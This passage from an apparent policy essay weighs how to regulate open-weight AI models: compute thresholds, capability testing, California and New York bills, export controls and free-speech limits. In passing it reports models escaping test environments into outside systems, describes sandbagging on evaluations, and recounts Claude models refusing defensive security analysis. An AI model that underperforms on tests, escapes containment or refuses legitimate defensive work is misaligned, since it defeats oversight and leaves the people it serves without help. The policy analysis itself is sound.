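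Even at the slower rate, regulators face the dilemma NTIA noted of whether to lower the threshold or keep the rule narrow. Heim and Koessler pointed out that regulators might not have to lower it as fast as algorithms improve, because society may get better at defending itself against a given ability. Whether it does depends on the danger, and the NCSC's warnings about cyberattacks in late 2026 suggest that cyber defenders are not keeping up.

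### Frontier models under 10^26

Kaplan's article provided a more direct test of the filter, reporting that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that many took far fewer and that outsiders tend to overestimate the figure. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thought that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 in a single run, though it would still need a lot of compute for experiments and for producing training data.

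On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not get under the number by leaving out a stage. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in reply that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Nesov had guessed that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and lowered the guess after the disclosure. If a close observer can be off by that much, regulators will struggle to catch a developer that under-reports, at least without records from the computing supplier.

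This is a serious failure for a rule set at 10^26, because later tests can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, but nobody has to test a model that it misses. A 10^26 rule might still catch the very largest models, but it would miss others that are among the world's most capable. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, so they are even less likely to require that much compute.

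What the disclosure means for 10^25 is less clear, because Anthropic did not say how many of its models fell below that lower number. A tenfold cut would probably bring many of them back in, but at sixfold a year it makes up for only 15 months of progress. Some strong open-weight models were already under it in 2024. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released that December and described as comparable to leading closed models, has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

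6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU threshold. The European Commission could still designate such a model as posing systemic risk, but it would first have to know about the model.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has urged lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOPs. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that this would impose costs on smaller developers and favour richer laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks said leading models use roughly 10^27 FLOPs, about a hundred times the proposed threshold. Four days later, Kaplan's figures showed that some frontier models use less than a tenth of the amount Sacks gave.

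The worry about a growing caseload is still reasonable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26. These median projections date from early 2025 and may be too high if other developers also use less compute than outsiders assume. A regulator could handle 165 notifications, but checking 165 sets of safety tests would take far more staff and expertise.

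### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A capability threshold avoids the problem of efficiency, since a dangerous ability is equally dangerous however little compute went into it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with cruder compute thresholds and with more ambitious risk thresholds, which directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. A risk threshold might be, for instance, that a model must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage.

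Other industries set limits on risk directly. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model nearly as confidently. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a tolerable level of risk, working out which abilities would push the risk above it, and then testing models for those abilities. They would use compute only to help decide which models to test.

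How much risk a model's capabilities create depends on its safeguards, most of which are lost once the weights are public. The same limit on risk therefore implies a lower capability threshold for publishing weights than for offering a hosted service. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. One of the two organisations behind the framework is Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues add that modifying and running the largest models takes substantial compute and expertise, so at the frontier the risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers.

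### Testing a model that anyone can change

A developer that tests only the version it plans to upload learns little about what users will be able to do with it. The developer also has to test the model with its refusals removed, fine-tuned on the dangerous task, and given the tools and running time an attacker could obtain. To measure the marginal risk, it has to compare the results with what people can do using what is already available. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one way to do this for biology, in which novices work through a simulation of the key steps of an attack, some with the model and some without.

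OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models in roughly this way before it published their weights in August 2025, though without the trial on novices. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI acted as skilled attackers and tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating a threat and gave the model a web browser. For cyberattacks, they trained it to solve "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system. They then compared its performance with that of other open-weight models and o3, OpenAI's closed model.

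In both fields the modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, which was below OpenAI's "High" capability level. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what was available. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for publishing.

Testing a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss is much stronger than testing only the released version, and it addresses the objection that fine-tuning can undo a developer's safeguards. OpenAI also knows more about training models than most attackers do, so its attempt was probably close to the best anyone could manage at the time. But someone in 2027 could fine-tune gpt-oss with better techniques, or on outputs from much stronger models, and might push it past the capability level OpenAI tested against. Comparing it with existing open-weight models can also hide a gradual rise in risk, so the comparison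 with a fixed capability level is more reassuring.

### What capability tests miss

Heim and Koessler object that capability tests come late, because a developer can run them only after paying to train the model. The delay matters a good deal for rules about training, such as how well a company must guard the weights during a run, but less for rules about publication. Publication becomes irreversible when the developer uploads the weights, and the developer can finish testing before then, as OpenAI did.

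When a release can't be undone, a test that wrongly suggests a model is safe is the more serious problem. A test can show that a model has an ability, but if the model fails, the testers may only have used the wrong prompt or stopped too soon. Small changes in wording can change the results a lot, and researchers disagree about what an adequate test looks like. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, called for research proposals in this area partly because it thought capability evaluations were not on track for the role policymakers had given them.

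Developers can also choose the tests that suit them. Kaplan thinks a broad capability index is fairly safe from manipulation, since a company that wanted a low score would have to make its product worse or lie. This is persuasive for general ability, where customers want high scores, but less so for the tests that matter most here. Few customers care how well a model answers questions about pathogens, so a developer loses little by testing that ability half-heartedly.

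A model may deliberately underperform on a test, either unprompted or because its developer arranged it, which researchers call "sandbagging". This is easier for a model that recognises the test. 机器之心 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 behaved best of four recent models in Anthropic's automated audits, which looked for misaligned behaviour rather than dangerous abilities, but also showed the most awareness that it was being tested. Kaplan treated the good result as preliminary partly for that reason. Training a model directly on the dangerous task, as Wallace and colleagues did, probably makes sandbagging harder, because the training rewards success. But it takes far more work than running a standard set of questions, and a regulator would have to repeat much of that work to check a developer's claim.

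## Rules and proposals on releasing weights, 2024 to 2026

Legislators in California and New York passed bills that would have banned developers from releasing dangerously capable models, but neither ban took effect. Under the remaining American rules, developers provide documents, report incidents or undergo voluntary tests. Since July 2026 the fiercest arguments have been about Chinese open-weight models, whose developers are largely beyond the reach of American law.

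### California and New York

All three state bills used the compute threshold from Biden's order, 10^26 operations. They differed in what a developer above it had to do.

| Bill | Trigger | Main duties | Can it stop publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Over 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Safety protocol, ability to shut the model down, yearly audits, incident reports | Yes, if the release carries an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" |
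| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Over 10^26 operations; heavier duties for developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Published safety framework, a report with each new model, incident reports | No |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025, with 2026 amendments) | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours | No |

SB 1047 defined critical harm as mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage, and harms of similar gravity. Open-weight developers objected most loudly to the bill's shutdown requirement. State senator Scott Wiener's first draft defined a full shutdown as stopping a model and all its copies and derivatives, which could be read as including copies on other people's machines. Under that reading, no developer of an open-weight model could have complied. Wiener then narrowed the requirement to copies under the developer's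 own control, so a company could publish its weights and still comply.

The ban on risky releases was the bigger obstacle in the final bill, because it also covered derivatives. A fine-tuned copy counted as the original developer's derivative unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 12 trillion tokens of further training. As under the EU AI Act, the original developer would therefore have had to plan for users removing the model's refusals.

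Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This was a reasonable criticism of the bill's trigger but not a reason to drop its release ban, which legislators could have tied to a capability test instead.

A year later Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, which kept the compute threshold but dropped the ban. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Each company decides what to promise in its framework, but one that promised to withhold the weights of certain models could be fined up to $1 million for publishing them.

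New York's RAISE Act also contained a release ban when the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to SB 53, and the amendments removed the ban. Finn (2026) notes in *Beyond FLOPs* that every AI rule has to settle which models it covers. New York's original bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, however few operations it took.

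In June 2026, members of both parties in Congress released a draft that would set up a federal framework and temporarily preempt some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

### The export rule of January 2025

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued an export rule that treated some model weights like advanced chips. It created a control category, ECCN 4E091, and companies would have needed a licence to send weights in that category to most countries. The threshold was again 10^26 operations. But as *The Open Weight Paradox* points out, the rule excluded any model whose weights were public.

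Part of the reason was legal. An article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, explains that US export regulations do not cover "published" information, meaning information generally available to the public. The Commerce Department had also judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download the open one instead.

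This gave developers an odd incentive to publish their weights, because they needed permission to send secret weights to a foreign data centre but not to release the same weights to everyone. An article in Just Security defended exempting open models, arguing that controls on public information would not fully contain it and would damage innovation and American influence. That argument is persuasive for weights already in circulation but weaker for unreleased models, because a licence requirement could still prevent their release.

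On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

### June 2026: voluntary testing and a compulsory licence

Trump's policy classifies frontier models by capability instead of compute. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House order of 2 June, directed agencies to build a classified benchmark for cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how well a model must perform on it to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners.

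All of this is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in that section authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance for publishing a model. It also leaves out biological weapons. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer has to ask the government whether its model is over the threshold.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used its existing export powers to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). According to another Lawfare article, officials had cited a possible way around the models' cyber safeguards, and this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an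 AI model.

The day after the directive, the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released the weights of GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised that anyone, anywhere, could use the model. Anthropic could obey the directive because its models were closed. If Anthropic had published the weights, the export rules probably would not have applied to them, because the rules exclude published information.

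### Kimi K3 and the gap

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights later that month. The model scored 57 on a general index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, just behind Claude Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

Observers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that before Kimi K3, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had put that gap at six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, compared countries and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan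 Lambert thought the new model had cut the gap to perhaps three to five months. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz put it at four months or more, with six as his best guess.

Kimi K3 was further behind on the abilities that matter most for release. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The best closed models wrote exploits that could run an attacker's code for an average of 20 of these vulnerabilities, while Kimi K3 did so for none.

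In the other test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result shows a danger mainly to small, poorly protected companies. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, while the testers had to disable the American models' safeguards to measure what they could do.

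That lead may not have lasted long. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes this finding in a joint report with the House's select committee on China and adds that someone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of compute.

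Kimi K3's training compute is uncertain. Moonshot did not disclose how many tokens or chips it used, according to the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻, in *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page, which accompanies the weights, does give 104 billion active parameters. Pretraining therefore took roughly

6 × (104 × 10^9) ≈ 6.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token

At that rate, Moonshot would have needed about 16 trillion training tokens to cross the EU's 10^25 threshold and about 160 trillion to reach the 10^26 threshold in the California and New York laws. Meta and DeepSeek used around 15 trillion for their largest models of 2024. Kimi K3 could be on either side of the EU threshold, depending on the size of its training set and how much reinforcement learning followed. It is probably well below the California and New York threshold.

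### Prohibition, testing or exemption

Moonshot's Kimi K3 alarmed US officials. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). In 2025, the Commerce Department had already considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would in effect have required American companies to get a licence to use their models.

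On 24 July, well over a hundred companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter hosted by Microsoft. They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that altered copies are hard to trace. But they opposed prohibiting open weights, because open models let customers keep their own data and avoid depending on one supplier, and because defenders need tools as capable as the attackers'.

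A break-in that same month gives some support to their point about defence. Two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face's staff asked Claude models to help analyse the attack, the models refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish studying an exploit from launching one. The staff then made progress with a version of GLM-5.2. Brookings recounts the incident in *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). The case shows that overly broad safeguards can hurt defenders, though a developer could also fix this by giving vetted security teams a closed model with fewer restrictions.

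Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter in a statement on the Anthropic website. He said he had never wanted to ban open weights and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. His main disagreement was over whether broad access favours defenders. In biology, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even if all goes well. He therefore wanted all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

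Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit if regulators slowed its open competitors, just as Nvidia benefits from selling chips to everyone who runs open models. Amodei's argument doesn't depend on that interest, though. The letter's signatories cite open-source software, but nobody can patch the human immune system as quickly as a program. Amodei left open the important question of what happens to a model that fails the test. A developer can release a closed model with stronger monitoring, but a regulator would need the power to forbid publication of an open one. Otherwise, the developer could publish it despite the result.

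In August, the Trump administration's new review framework reportedly exempted open-weight models made by American companies, and the White House had no plans to publish the text, according to Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, took the exclusion to cover Chinese open models too, but outsiders cannot confirm this without the text.

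MacCarthy considered the exemption a mistake. During cybersecurity testing, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the model's successor, and MacCarthy argued that wider access was no reason to test it less. The usual objection is that testing an open model is pointless when users can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy replied that users can also get around a closed model's safeguards through fine-tuning and distillation. That understates the difference, since the developer of a closed model can still spot and ban such users. A better reply is that the tests should measure the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

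MacCarthy also wanted the government to ban models that fail. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 report on open-weight policy, instead proposes that developers restrict access more tightly to models that a risk assessment finds more dangerous. A developer might publish a low-risk model in full, give a riskier one only to vetted researchers, and offer the most dangerous only through a hosted service. This preserves many of the research benefits that a ban would lose, but someone still has to decide which tier a model belongs in.

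### Danger and country of origin

All these proposals depend on what a model can do, while most of the measures the US government has considered against Chinese models depend on who made the model. A rule based on origin would restrict a harmless Chinese open-weight model but not a dangerous American one.

On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees released a joint report. Its recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, requiring an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, and funding American open alternatives (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). In September, Congress had advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).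 None of these measures would prevent anyone from publishing weights.

The chairmen's best argument is the comparison with Huawei. Small American phone companies bought its equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor now use Chinese models for similar reasons. Those models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. Some newer licences also require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

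These are risks to the companies and agencies that use the models, and limiting such use addresses them but does little about misuse. As Amodei pointed out, people planning cyberattacks or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The House report cites break-ins at several South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese-made hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. A U.S. procurement rule would not have hindered that attacker. Brookings adds that a ban would invite retaliation and weaken American developers' incentive to make better models.

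Origin is also hard to define. The version of GLM-5.2 that helped Hugging Face came from Nvidia, which had compressed Z.ai's weights so the model would run faster. Rio de Janeiro's city government has published its own model built on Alibaba's Qwen. A rule would have to specify how much further training, if any, turns a Chinese model into an American or Brazilian one.

On 16 October, China published a draft list of 23 AI technologies that would need export licences, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers running restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported in *MOFCOM's New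 Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

The exemption protects Kimi K3 and everything else already online. But if open-source exports need even a simplified licence, Chinese officials could refuse one for a model its developer has not yet uploaded. That would let them block a model's first release, a power that neither federal nor state rules for open models give officials in the United States. Chinese officials say one aim is to prevent misuse, but they could also use such a power to protect a commercial or military lead.

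### Where a ban could work

MacCarthy argued that if a government banned a model, most people would struggle to get it, because they download weights from sites such as Hugging Face and run large models on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, thinks a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans, because copies spread around the world within minutes.

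A ban, like a recall, would be more effective against a large model than a small one. Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up roughly 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. Holding them requires at least eighteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. Few criminals own that much hardware, so cloud providers could help enforce a ban, provided they can recognize the model when a customer runs it under another name.

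The effect of a ban also depends on the type of harm. MacCarthy compares a ban to laws against guns and child sexual abuse material, which reduce harm even though some people break them. The comparison works fairly well for ordinary cybercrime, where many attackers have modest skills and a little extra difficulty deters some of them. It is weaker for an engineered pandemic, because a single determined group could cause one using a copy of the weights saved before the ban.

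Foreign publishers are harder to regulate. The United States could require safety tests for companies that sell to American customers, as MacCarthy proposes, but a company that gives its weights away may not need those customers. Amodei and MacCarthy both conclude that China would have to take part. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

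### Weights as speech

American developers could also challenge a ban in court, as NTIA expected in 2024. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

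A government defending a release ban would rely on *Corley*. Its argument would be easier to make for weights than for source code, because no person writes weights line by line and hardly anyone can read them. Developers could answer that researchers study and publish weights as part of scientific work, and that requiring permission before publication is a prior restraint, which American courts treat with particular suspicion. A ban tied to a measured ability, such as writing working exploits, would probably be easier to defend than one tied to compute, because the government could point to the function it was trying to stop.

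Rules based on a model's country of origin raise a different problem. Foreign companies abroad have no First Amendment rights, but the Supreme Court recognised in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) that Americans have a right to receive foreign publications. The main sanctions statute also bars the president from blocking trade in "informational materials", and a court would have to decide whether weights fall into that category. In January 2025 the Court let Congress force the sale or closure of TikTok in the United States, chiefly because of the data its Chinese owner could collect. That reasoning applies poorly to a downloaded model, because an American company can run it without sending data to China.
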